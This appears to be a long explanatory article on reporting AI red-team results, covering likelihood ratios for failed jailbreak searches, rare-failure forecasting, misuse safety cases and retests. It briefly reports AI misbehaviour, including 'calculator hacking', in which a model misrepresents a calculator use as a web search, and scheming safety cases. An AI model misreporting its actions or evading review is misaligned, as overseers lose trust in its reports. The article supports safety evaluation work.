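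The ratio also depends on the competing proposition. The Regulator notes that a simple denial, such as "the suspect did not do it", tends to produce the highest ratio, and asks experts to state this limitation. "The safeguard has no bypass" is such a denial. In practice, the alternative to an easily found bypass may be one that is harder to find. If the team would find the harder one 40% of the time and the easier one 70% of the time, finding nothing is only twice as probable with the harder bypass as with the easier one (0.6/0.3).

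A higher-level claim involves more uncertainties. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* makes this point about blood at a crime scene. Evidence about whose blood it is has a different ratio from evidence about who committed the crime, because the blood may be unrelated to the crime or the person may have left it innocently. Likewise, an attacker may not need a universal bypass to get prohibited help. Suppose half of the possible routes to such help don't involve one, and the team's search could not have revealed them. Then, if an attacker can get help, the search has a 65% chance of finding nothing (half of 30% plus half of 100%), and the ratio is only about 1.5.

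For a count such as result (b), the propositions can be two possible success rates. Each attempt fails with probability 1 minus the rate, so for n independent failures the ratio in favour of the lower rate is:

[(1 − lower rate) / (1 − higher rate)]^n

The table applies this to 3,000 failures, assuming that the attempts are independent and the judge misses nothing.

| Success rates compared | Ratio in favour of the lower rate |
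|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 4.5 |
| 0.1% and zero | 20 |
| 1% and 0.5% | More than 3 million |

The same 3,000 failed attacks are overwhelming evidence against a success rate of 1% but barely help distinguish between two very low rates. A team could therefore make the evidence look as strong as it liked by choosing which propositions to compare after seeing the results.

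Kaur uses the formula to calculate how many prompts must produce no failures for the evidence to favour half the suspected failure rate over the full rate by a factor of ten. The number is 458 for a suspected rate of 1% and 46,049 for 0.01%. A standard set of a few hundred prompts can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

### Why a reproduced success needs no ratio

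A single success can also favour either the higher or the lower of two rates, depending on which rates are compared. Kaur considers one harmful output from 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench. This result favours a rate of 0.1% over 0.05% by a factor of about 1.5. But it favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average.

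If the question is whether the system can produce the harmful output at all, neither ratio matters, and Kaur instead puts the ratio at 1 divided by the chance that the procedure reports a false success. Once the team has reproduced the output and an expert has checked it, that chance is close to zero and the ratio is very large. The report can then state that the system produced the output and how the team confirmed it, without needing to give a number.

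A ratio might help with the separate question of whether a novice could use the output, if the team knew how often novices complete the task with and without the system.

### Likelihood ratios in AI evaluation

Few people have used likelihood ratios to report AI red-team results. Kaur's paper is the most direct attempt. It defines the value of a failed search by the chance that the search succeeds against a dangerous system and the chance that it "succeeds" against an acceptable one. In an illustration with invented rates, a search succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous systems and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. One failure is then nine times as probable if the system is acceptable as it is if the system is dangerous (0.9/0.1). A test with fixed prompts would need about 4,400 failures to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

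If the search succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio drops to 1.5. A failed search can therefore be weak evidence even when the search usually succeeds against dangerous systems. In result (c), the second probability is zero, because nobody can demonstrate a working bypass if none exists.

Estimating the first probability requires a reference system known to have the problem, which the planted flaws in result (d) provide. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Her proposed reporting template includes both probabilities and their ratio. In a preliminary review of nine documents published by leading developers, she found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials.

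*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Two of them considered whether the test results were more likely if the argument's claims were true than if they were false. They found that this made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. They did not report numerical likelihood ratios, because the probabilities would have been subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

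Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, also found it difficult to put a number on confidence in a whole safety argument. To be 95% confident in a fragment of the argument with seven independent parts, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part, and they doubted that anyone could justify such figures. A likelihood ratio is easier to defend for a single search with a measured detection rate than for an argument that combines many kinds of evidence.

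### How precisely to state a ratio

The Regulator's 2026 guidance ties the precision of a ratio to the data behind it. The red-team examples in the table are invented.

| Basis for the probabilities | How to report the ratio | Red-team example |
|---|---|---|
| A large, relevant data set of good quality | Two significant figures from 10 upwards, one below 10 | An automated search tested on 2,000 realistic planted flaws: "about 12 times more probable" |
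| Structured data that are limited but open to inspection by other experts | An order of magnitude, with a verbal equivalent | A team tested on ten planted flaws: "between one and ten times more probable" |
| Experience alone | Words only, with a statement that the opinion rests solely on experience | A team that has never searched for planted flaws: "slightly more probable, in our experience" |

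If an expert combines several kinds of data, the least precise kind determines how she reports the result. Even with excellent data, she would report the 3.3 in result (c) as 3.

The Regulator's verbal scale runs from observations that are "no more probable" under one proposition (a ratio between about 1 and 3) through "slightly more probable" (3 to 10) and "more probable" (10 to 100) to "much more" and "very much more probable". Experts must use judgment near a boundary, and the report should include the whole scale. Nobody should convert the words back into a number. The Regulator thinks a single observation is unlikely to justify a ratio above 1,000 without a relevant, high-quality data set.

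Result (c) falls close to the boundary at 3, so the team must decide between "slightly more probable" and the lowest band's phrase, which means the search was no help. That band is questionable for red teams. Three independent searches with a ratio of 2.5 each have a combined ratio of about 16, but a reader who saw only the words would think none of them had helped. The team should therefore report both the verbal conclusion and how many planted flaws it found.

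### Checking whether reported ratios are right

An expert can follow the logic correctly and still report ratios that are far too high, so researchers test the method on cases with known answers. In the cartridge-case study by Guyll and colleagues, for instance, the share of inconclusive answers was between five and six times as high for different-gun pairs as for same-gun pairs, so an inconclusive answer favoured different guns by that ratio. Unlike the share of declared matches that are right, this ratio doesn't depend on how many same-gun pairs the organisers included.

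Many researchers summarise the quality of a whole set of ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) review in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*. Each test case receives a penalty of log₂(1 + R), where R is the reported ratio in favour of the false proposition. The cost is the average of two means:

Cllr = ½ × (mean penalty when A is true + mean penalty when B is true)

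A perfect method has a cost of 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1 has a cost of 1, because log₂(2) is 1. The penalty for a ratio in the wrong direction rises with its strength, from about 1.6 for a ratio of 2 to about 6.7 for a ratio of 100.

Suppose a red team searches ten systems that have a universal bypass and ten that don't. It finds and proves seven of the ten bypasses, so those cases receive no penalty. For the other 13 systems, it has to choose a likelihood ratio in favour of "no bypass".

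| Ratio the team reports after a failed search | Penalty for each of the 3 missed bypasses | Penalty for each of the 10 systems without one | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The accurate ratio scores best. Reporting 100 scores slightly worse than reporting 1 for every system, including the seven whose bypasses the team found. Reporting 1 after every failed search scores better than reporting 100, but it ignores the evidence those searches provide.

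Researchers can divide the cost into two parts. They replace the reported ratios with the best possible values that keep the cases in the same order, then calculate the cost again. The recalculated cost comes from the method's limited ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. The difference between the original cost and the recalculated one comes from ratios that are too high or too low. In the example, the bypasses that the team missed account for 0.51, and reporting a ratio of 100 adds 0.50 because that ratio is too high.

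Like any score on planted flaws, the measure is unreliable if the flaws are few or unlike real ones. It also penalises false reassurance and false alarms equally, though a safety official may consider false reassurance worse. There is also no agreed standard for a good score. In 136 publications on automated forensic systems, van Lierop and colleagues found values from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition, and a value as high as 1.66 for face comparison. The studies used different data, so the reviewers recommend shared public test sets.

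Morrison objects to ratios that experts assign by judgment and never check against known cases. He fears that accepting them will delay the move to measured data and tested methods. The Regulator allows such ratios if the expert discloses their basis. Morrison's stricter position suits red teams better, because testers who have never searched for planted flaws have little idea how much they miss.

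### Whose ratio the reader should use

Lund and Iyer, who work at NIST, accept Bayes' rule but argue that it doesn't justify the common practice of multiplying a juror's prior odds by an expert's likelihood ratio. The rule describes how one person should update their own beliefs, using their own prior odds and their own likelihood ratio.

One of their reasons is that a ratio can depend on beliefs that the expert and the reader don't share. For example, the calculation for "any universal bypass" assumed a 50% chance that a bypass would be of a new kind. A reader who puts that chance at 90% gets a ratio of 1.2 from the same search, and one who puts it at 10% gets 2.8. The red team has no special authority to choose among these estimates.

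The likelihood ratio also depends on which statistical model the expert chooses. Lund and Iyer reanalysed a textbook case that compares how glass fragments from a broken window and from a suspect bend light. The textbook analysis modelled measurements within one window with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Many other distributions fitted the data acceptably, and the choice among them substantially changed the ratio.

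Another test included 100,000 comparisons between simulated prints from different fingers, and none scored above 36 for similarity. For a score of 37, the data therefore set a lower limit on the likelihood ratio but no upper limit. A red team that found all ten planted flaws would have the same problem. Its estimated detection probability would be 100% and its estimated ratio infinite, but the 95% interval for the ratio would start at about 3.

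Lund and Iyer propose that experts set out their assumptions from the strictest to the loosest and give the range of ratios for each. They call the arrangement of assumptions a lattice and the widening ranges an uncertainty pyramid. A simple version for result (c) would be:

| Assumption | Ratio in favour of no bypass |
|---|---|
| The team finds exactly 70% of such bypasses | 3.3 |
| The ten planted flaws are a fair sample of the bypasses that matter | 1.5 to 15 |
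| A real bypass may also be of a kind that the team cannot find | 1 to 15 |

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, call the objection a straw man. They agree that a juror must use her own ratio and say that nobody has recommended otherwise. In their account, an expert explains how she reached her ratio, lawyers question her, and the jury accepts, rejects or adapts it. They also deny that a ratio has a "true value" from which the expert's could deviate, because a ratio describes what a particular person knows.

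They welcome tests of how much a ratio depends on its assumptions, but point out that the choice of statistical model often accounts for only a small part of the variation. The order of magnitude is usually what matters. They also worry that restricting ratios to fields with plenty of data would let other experts return to illogical conclusions. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) published a separate critical commentary on Lund and Iyer's article.

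The statisticians Lund and Iyer returned to the argument in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024). They collected passages from the forensic literature that they think endorse or indirectly encourage using the expert's ratio in place of one's own, a practice they call "deferential Bayes". They also argue that readers need an expert's test results to form their own ratio. If two experts give the same opinion, but one has made no errors in many realistic tests and the other has made several errors in a few tests, the first expert's opinion deserves more weight. Readers who were told only that both experts used a "validated method" would not see this difference.

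The two sides agree that readers should make up their own minds and that experts should disclose their reasoning. Gittelson and colleagues rely on the courtroom to make this happen, but most readers of a red-team report never get to question the team. Lund and Iyer's concern is therefore stronger for red teaming than for a trial. The report should give readers what they need to replace the team's ratio with their own. For example:

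"We found no universal bypass. In an earlier trial, we found 7 of 10 planted flaws. If a real bypass is as easy to find as those flaws, our result is about 3 times as probable without a universal bypass as with one (range 1.5 to 15). The figure would be lower if real bypasses are harder to find."

This wording gives both the figure and the order of magnitude, which is more detail than the Regulator recommends for limited data. The range beside the 3 makes readers less likely to take it as precise.

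### When to give no ratio

A red team should not calculate a likelihood ratio for a failed search if nobody has measured how often the search would find a bypass when one exists. Kaur argues that readers cannot weigh such a result at all. The team can still describe the search and say that its detection probability is unknown.

The team also needs a competing proposition. A developer might ask whether the results support its claim that a safeguard is "robust" without describing one that is not. The Regulator lets experts supply the missing proposition if they have enough information, provided they label it as their own and offer to revisit the evaluation. Otherwise, they should explain that they cannot assess the strength of the evidence.

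Some tests can't distinguish between the propositions, whatever the result. An example is a test that an AI agent always recognises and behaves well in. The Regulator expects experts to check for this problem before they begin, and to tell the client if the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 for every possible outcome. A red team that checks in advance may be able to design a better test.

A bypass search with a low detection probability may still be worth running, because a success would prove that a bypass exists. If the team would find an existing bypass only 5% of the time, however, a failure has a likelihood ratio of just 1.05 in favor of the claim that no bypass exists, and the report should describe it as negligible evidence.

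## Moving from findings to a statement of residual risk

A safeguard that stops almost every attack can still leave a serious risk if enough people try to get past it, or if a single success is enough for a disaster. A weak safeguard may matter little if the answers it is meant to block are available in any library. Turning a success rate or a likelihood ratio into a risk estimate therefore requires estimating how many people will attack, how capable they are, what they gain and what other obstacles they face.

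### The quantities between a finding and a harm

A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected extra harm = number of attackers × chance that an attacker gets usable help × extra chance of completing the harmful act with that help × damage per act

The word "extra" matters because some attackers would succeed without the AI system. The table breaks the chain into smaller steps.

| Quantity | What the red team can measure | What others must supply |
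|---|---|---|
| How many people try | Nothing | The developer's usage records, police and intelligence reports |
| Their skill and persistence | The skill and time of its own testers | A judgment of how attackers compare with the testers |
| How often they get past the safeguards | A success rate or hours of search, for stated methods | The effect of account bans and other measures that the test left out |
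| What success gives them | The outputs | Experts in the harm, or trials that compare people with and without the system |
| Which other barriers remain | Usually nothing | Experts on materials, equipment and policing |
| How bad the harm is | Nothing | Specialists such as epidemiologists or economists |

People can disagree about whether an attack achieved anything. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

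Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. The levels run from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets a 0, even if it works on many kinds of task. Raters may raise the calculated level but not lower it. The scale can help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it leaves out how many people will attack and how much damage they will do.

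### Working through result (b)

In result (b), the team confirmed no successes in 3,000 attempts, which gave an upper limit of 0.11% on the success rate. A million similar attempts could therefore yield anywhere from zero to about 1,100 successes.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the number of queries. That number also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The paper compared a strict definition, which counted only harmful answers, with broader ones that also counted gibberish or any answer that was not a refusal. The ratio between two models' failure rates changed with the definition. Likewise, the 1,100 in result (b) is the number of outputs that an expert would confirm as successes by whatever criterion the team used.

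The number of people who obtain such an output depends on how the attempts are spread. The scenarios below are invented. The first three assume that every attempt has the same 0.11% chance.

| Scenario | Successful attempts | People with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people make 100 attempts each | Up to 1,100 | Up to about 1,040 |
| The developer blocks each person after ten attempts | Up to 110 | Up to about 110 |
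| The developer blocks each account after ten attempts, but everyone opens five accounts | Up to 550 | Up to about 535 |
| 50 skilled attackers each have a 20% chance of finding a universal bypass | The 0.11% limit does not apply | About 10, plus anyone they tell |

Blocking accounts cuts the risk by nine-tenths if blocked users can't come back, but by only half if each can open four more accounts. The red team can't tell which figure is closer to the truth unless someone has tested how hard it is to open a new account.

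The last scenario has the fewest attackers and the worst possible outcome. If one of the ten publishes the bypass, all 10,000 less skilled people can use it. Result (b) provides almost no evidence about this, and reporting an average of ten successful people a year would hide that the number could jump to thousands.

In the first scenario, suppose 2% of the 1,040 people go on to commit the harmful act, and 1.5% of the 1,040 would have done so without the system. The system then adds about five acts a year. If the true figure is 3% rather than 2%, it adds about 16. A modest change in one expert's guess triples the estimate, even though the red team's figure is unchanged.

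For result (b), the team could write: "A million attempts like ours would produce at most about 1,100 successes, at the 95% upper limit. We have not estimated how many people will try, how many will use better methods, or what they could do with the output."

### Forecasting failures too rare to test

People send AI systems billions of queries a day, so a developer may need to know about failures that a test of a few thousand prompts will probably miss.

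Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request, even without trying to attack the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

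An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so false alarms accumulate here too. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one flag for about 63% of requests on its own.

Drawing 10,000 responses per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives 200 harmful answers in 1,000, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. Each answer then has a weight of 1/2,000, so the weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

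*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a method for estimating how rare a failure has become after safety training. The method compares the model's word probabilities before and after the training, reverses the change until failures are common enough to count, and then extrapolates back to the failure rate of the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. With about 1,000 labelled responses, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

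This method needs the full word probabilities of both versions, so an outside red team that can only chat with a system can't use it. But the paper's warning that "zero is not a rate" applies to everyone. Reichherzer and colleagues mention OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a 0.0% figure alongside a statement that the model made no attempt to get around an automated review. Readers need the number of samples to work out an upper limit on the true rate from such a figure.

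These methods estimate the failure rate for known prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures across a much larger set of prompts. Each prompt has its own probability p of producing the harmful output, and the highest p tends to rise as the set grows. The researchers found that the negative logarithm of the highest p shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

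For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 will succeed about 5% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close, and about a third were too low. Each forecast relied on the ten highest probabilities in the small set, so a few unusual prompts could shift it a lot.

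An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it may still distinguish a failure that will happen daily from one that will happen once a decade. More seriously, the method assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones and that attackers will not adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The method also needs p for each prompt, so the invented team can't apply it to result (b), where it knows only that each attempt failed.

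### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI forecasts failures in ordinary use by replaying past conversations. It removes the old model's last response, has the new model write another, and counts how often the new response is a failure. After release, it measures the real rate the same way to check the forecast.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well simulated deployment predicts model behavior after release, using about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half after release, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for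 the simulation.

But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The simulation did better where rates changed substantially, but nobody can know before release where that will happen. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

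OpenAI says the method can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages and does not replace red teaming. The study also left out business customers, temporary chats and API access, where some attackers may prefer to work. Red teaming and simulation therefore provide different parts of the evidence about residual risk, and a low failure rate in replayed conversations is weak evidence about the risk from people trying to cause harm.

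### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on what the model was unable to do. Once tests show that the unprotected model would help attackers, a developer can no longer make that kind of argument and has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

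*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might move from red-team findings to a statement of residual risk. The threat it considers is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need. Each red teamer tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number of answers against the time spent. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try.

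The developer then estimates how this delay affects attackers. If a novice would make Q requests a day without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. The model assumes that the novice then has the same chance of success as before, only later:

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Some attackers give up sooner than others. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long different attackers are willing to try.

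In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 novices make an attempt each year. Each needs 200 answers and can request five a day, so getting them all from an unprotected system takes 40 days. The red team's results suggest that the safeguards add 60 days. Any novice who persists until they have all 200 answers has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist | Expected successes a year |
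|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 120 | 3 | 0.3 |
| AI system without safeguards | 40 | 30 | 3.0 |
| AI system with safeguards | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |

The safeguards reduce the extra successes caused by the system from 2.7 a year to 0.2. But if they add only 20 days, and 15 novices persist for the resulting total of 60 days, the system adds 1.2 successes a year, six times as many. Result (c) could not show how much delay the safeguards add, because its testers worked for at most 60 hours each. A claimed delay of 60 days would extrapolate far beyond the data.

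Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if someone finds a universal jailbreak after release. In their example, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable threshold because attackers need time to use the answers. The developer could therefore justify promising to repair the system or restrict access within one month. This reasoning fails for harms that take days or need only a few answers, as the researchers acknowledge.

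Clymer and colleagues call their simulation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They list its assumptions and state that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them cautious. Among other things, they assume that the AI system affects risk only by saving attackers time, that attempts are independent, and that a new jailbreak does not attract more attackers. The last assumption seems doubtful if the jailbreak is famous. But choosing cautious values everywhere may not solve the problem, because readers will soon ignore a model that always predicts disaster.

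The developer supports many of the smaller claims with expert assessment, so the final figure can look like a measurement when its largest inputs are opinions. Such a model is still useful for finding out which opinion affects the figure most. In the example above, the developer would learn more from testing whether the delay is 20 days or 60 than from refining the estimate of how many novices try.

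A published safety argument may also express likelihood in words rather than numbers. The main sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include the claim that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In four supporting claims, this is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weaker arguments can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason, as can happen when several red teams miss the same flaw.

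### How developers word their conclusions

Recent documents from Anthropic and OpenAI contain claims at every level of the ladder described earlier. The Anthropic documents are the launch announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the system card published with it, and the *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions. The OpenAI documents are the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company's safety overview, and a post about the model's development.

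| Phrase | What kind of claim it is | What a reader also needs |
|---|---|---|
| "made safe for general use" (Fable 5) | Acceptability | How much risk the company accepted, and why |
| "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" (Mythos 5 without safeguards) | Attacker | How much of this help remains with safeguards |
| "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" (5.1 versions) | Null result about the safeguards | The effort, and any less severe jailbreaks |
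| "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" (Astra) | Comparison of safeguards | How robust either model is |
| "refuses 91.5% of requests" (Astra) | Rate on a set of hacking jailbreak tests | The source of the requests, and the rate after repeated tries |
| "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" (Astra) | Comparison of responses | The risk that remains |

OpenAI's comparisons can be accurate without showing that the remaining risk is low. On the hacking tests, the share of requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for the newer model, which is a large improvement. But if the tests mostly contained attacks that had worked on the older model, they would make the newer one look better than it is. Other safeguards, however, may stop some of the 8.5%. OpenAI's system card includes a good general caution that an absence of observed failures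 "does not establish reliability across settings".

Developers can report changes in their confidence, as Anthropic has done in its cards. In June, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it again reached its judgment on weapons "with some uncertainty", and it described the risk from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Readers learn more from these phrases than they would from "below the threshold", but they still can't tell how much risk counts as "low".

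Government testers have often reported findings without stating the remaining risk. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards. That time depended on both the safeguards and the Institute's staff, so to estimate the risk, somebody must judge how long a criminal would need.

Developers sometimes act without making that estimate. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards is a reasonable response to an inconclusive result, provided that nobody later cites them as proof that the models were dangerous.

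### What developers must report

Most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must explain in their safety reports why they consider the remaining systemic risks acceptable, so a list of red-team findings is not enough. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and update the report if they have reason to think the justification has been seriously weakened.

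California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that turns "we found no bypass" into "there is no bypass" is claiming more than its tests support, and could also be breaking the law.

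Neither set of rules prescribes a formula for getting from a success rate to a risk.

### What a retest shows

After a red team reports a flaw, the developer usually changes something and asks for a retest. Repeating the original prompt shows only whether that prompt still works. Suppose an attack succeeded on 40 of 50 goals before the repair and on none of the same 50 afterwards. The 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate for similar goals is then 5.8%. This is a real improvement, but the retest did not cover variations of the attack.

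The team should therefore also try new wordings, other languages and combinations with other attacks, ideally with testers who know what the developer changed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer worked and also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

In July 2026, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the filter blocks "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls. A retest report should say whether the cases it misses are spread across all requests, which means persistent attackers will eventually succeed, or confined to a few unusual ones.

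Some weaknesses can't be fully repaired. Sinha and colleagues compare them with Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors that manufacturers can't fully remove. The industry blocks known attacks where it can, makes new ones harder and adds other layers of defence. After a partial repair like this, a report should mark the individual attack as blocked but leave the weakness open.

### When a finding should expire

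A confirmed success remains true of the version the team tested, but it can stop being useful evidence about the current system as that system changes. Which findings are affected depends on the change.

| Change | What expires |
|---|---|
| A new model, or new tools for the same model | Success rates and null results, until the team has retested them |
| Looser safeguards | Null results in the affected subjects |
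| Tighter safeguards | Success rates for the affected attacks |
| A newly published attack | Null results from searches that did not try it |
| Better public tools | Estimates of how much the system helps attackers |
| Many more users, or a new group of them | Estimates of how many people will attack |

Developers make such changes often. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), version 5.2 in November. Between the first two releases, it also loosened Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, and it kept work such as virology off limits. Even so, a null result for biology from June would need retesting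 in August, because the filter that produced it had changed.

The remaining risk can change even if the main model and its filters stay the same. At its launch, Fable 5 passed blocked queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a developer replaces such a fallback model with a more capable one, attackers may get better answers.

Risk can also fall without any change to the system. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate 0 on Anthropic's draft scale, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak can also become more serious while the system stays the same, for instance when somebody publishes a method that took months of specialist work to find.

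A red team can't foresee every such change, and attackers may improve their methods without anyone noticing. The report should therefore give a date as well as a list of events. For result (c), it might read: "Unless someone has repeated the search, do not rely on this null result after 19 December, after any change to the model, its tools or its filters, or after the publication of an attack that we did not try."

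## Choosing the wording and checking the report

A report can contain the right figures, limits and expiry dates and still mislead its readers, because people often misunderstand an expert's wording. Researchers have tested this many times, but nearly always on mock jurors reading about a crime. Executives and regulators may have more time and more practice with technical documents, and nobody knows how well the results apply to them. Writers can use the experiments to spot wording that might mislead, but not to predict how often it will mislead a safety official.

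### How lay readers weigh expert evidence

In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (2025), Morrison, Bali and colleagues review 17 papers on how people respond to likelihood ratios. Many of the experiments asked participants how probable guilt was before and after reading the expert's evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the ratio that a participant in effect used. For example, if an expert reports a ratio of 100 and a mock juror raises her odds from 1:4 to 2:1, she has multiplied them by only 8.

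On average, participants gave the evidence less weight than the expert did in almost every study. When the expert reported a ratio of one million, the median participant often used a ratio below 10, whether the expert expressed the strength in numbers or in words. Some of this caution may be reasonable. Participants gave the same ratio more weight for DNA than for shoe prints, perhaps because they doubted that shoe prints could be so informative. Several experiments also presented evidence about who left a trace but asked about guilt, which depends on much more.

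Participants usually gave more weight to larger ratios, but the increase may have come in a single step. In one experiment with ratios of 5, 55, 550, 5,500 and 550,000, participants responded about equally to the lowest two and about equally to the highest three. Morrison and colleagues suspect a threshold between 100 and 450. If readers of red-team reports behave the same way, they will treat ratios of 3.3 and 15 alike, although a reader who starts at 80% should move to 55% with a ratio of 3.3 and to 21% with a ratio of 15.

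*Communicating Forensic Findings* (Koch, 2025) reports results that the psychologist Kristy Martire presented at a NIST workshop in June 2024. In these results, 69% of lay people could tell stronger evidence from weaker, and about 59% recognised that "1 in 1 million" equals "0.0001%". Only 24% changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and only 11% showed understanding when the measure was avoiding logical fallacies. Many people can therefore tell which of two results is stronger and still draw the wrong conclusions from them.

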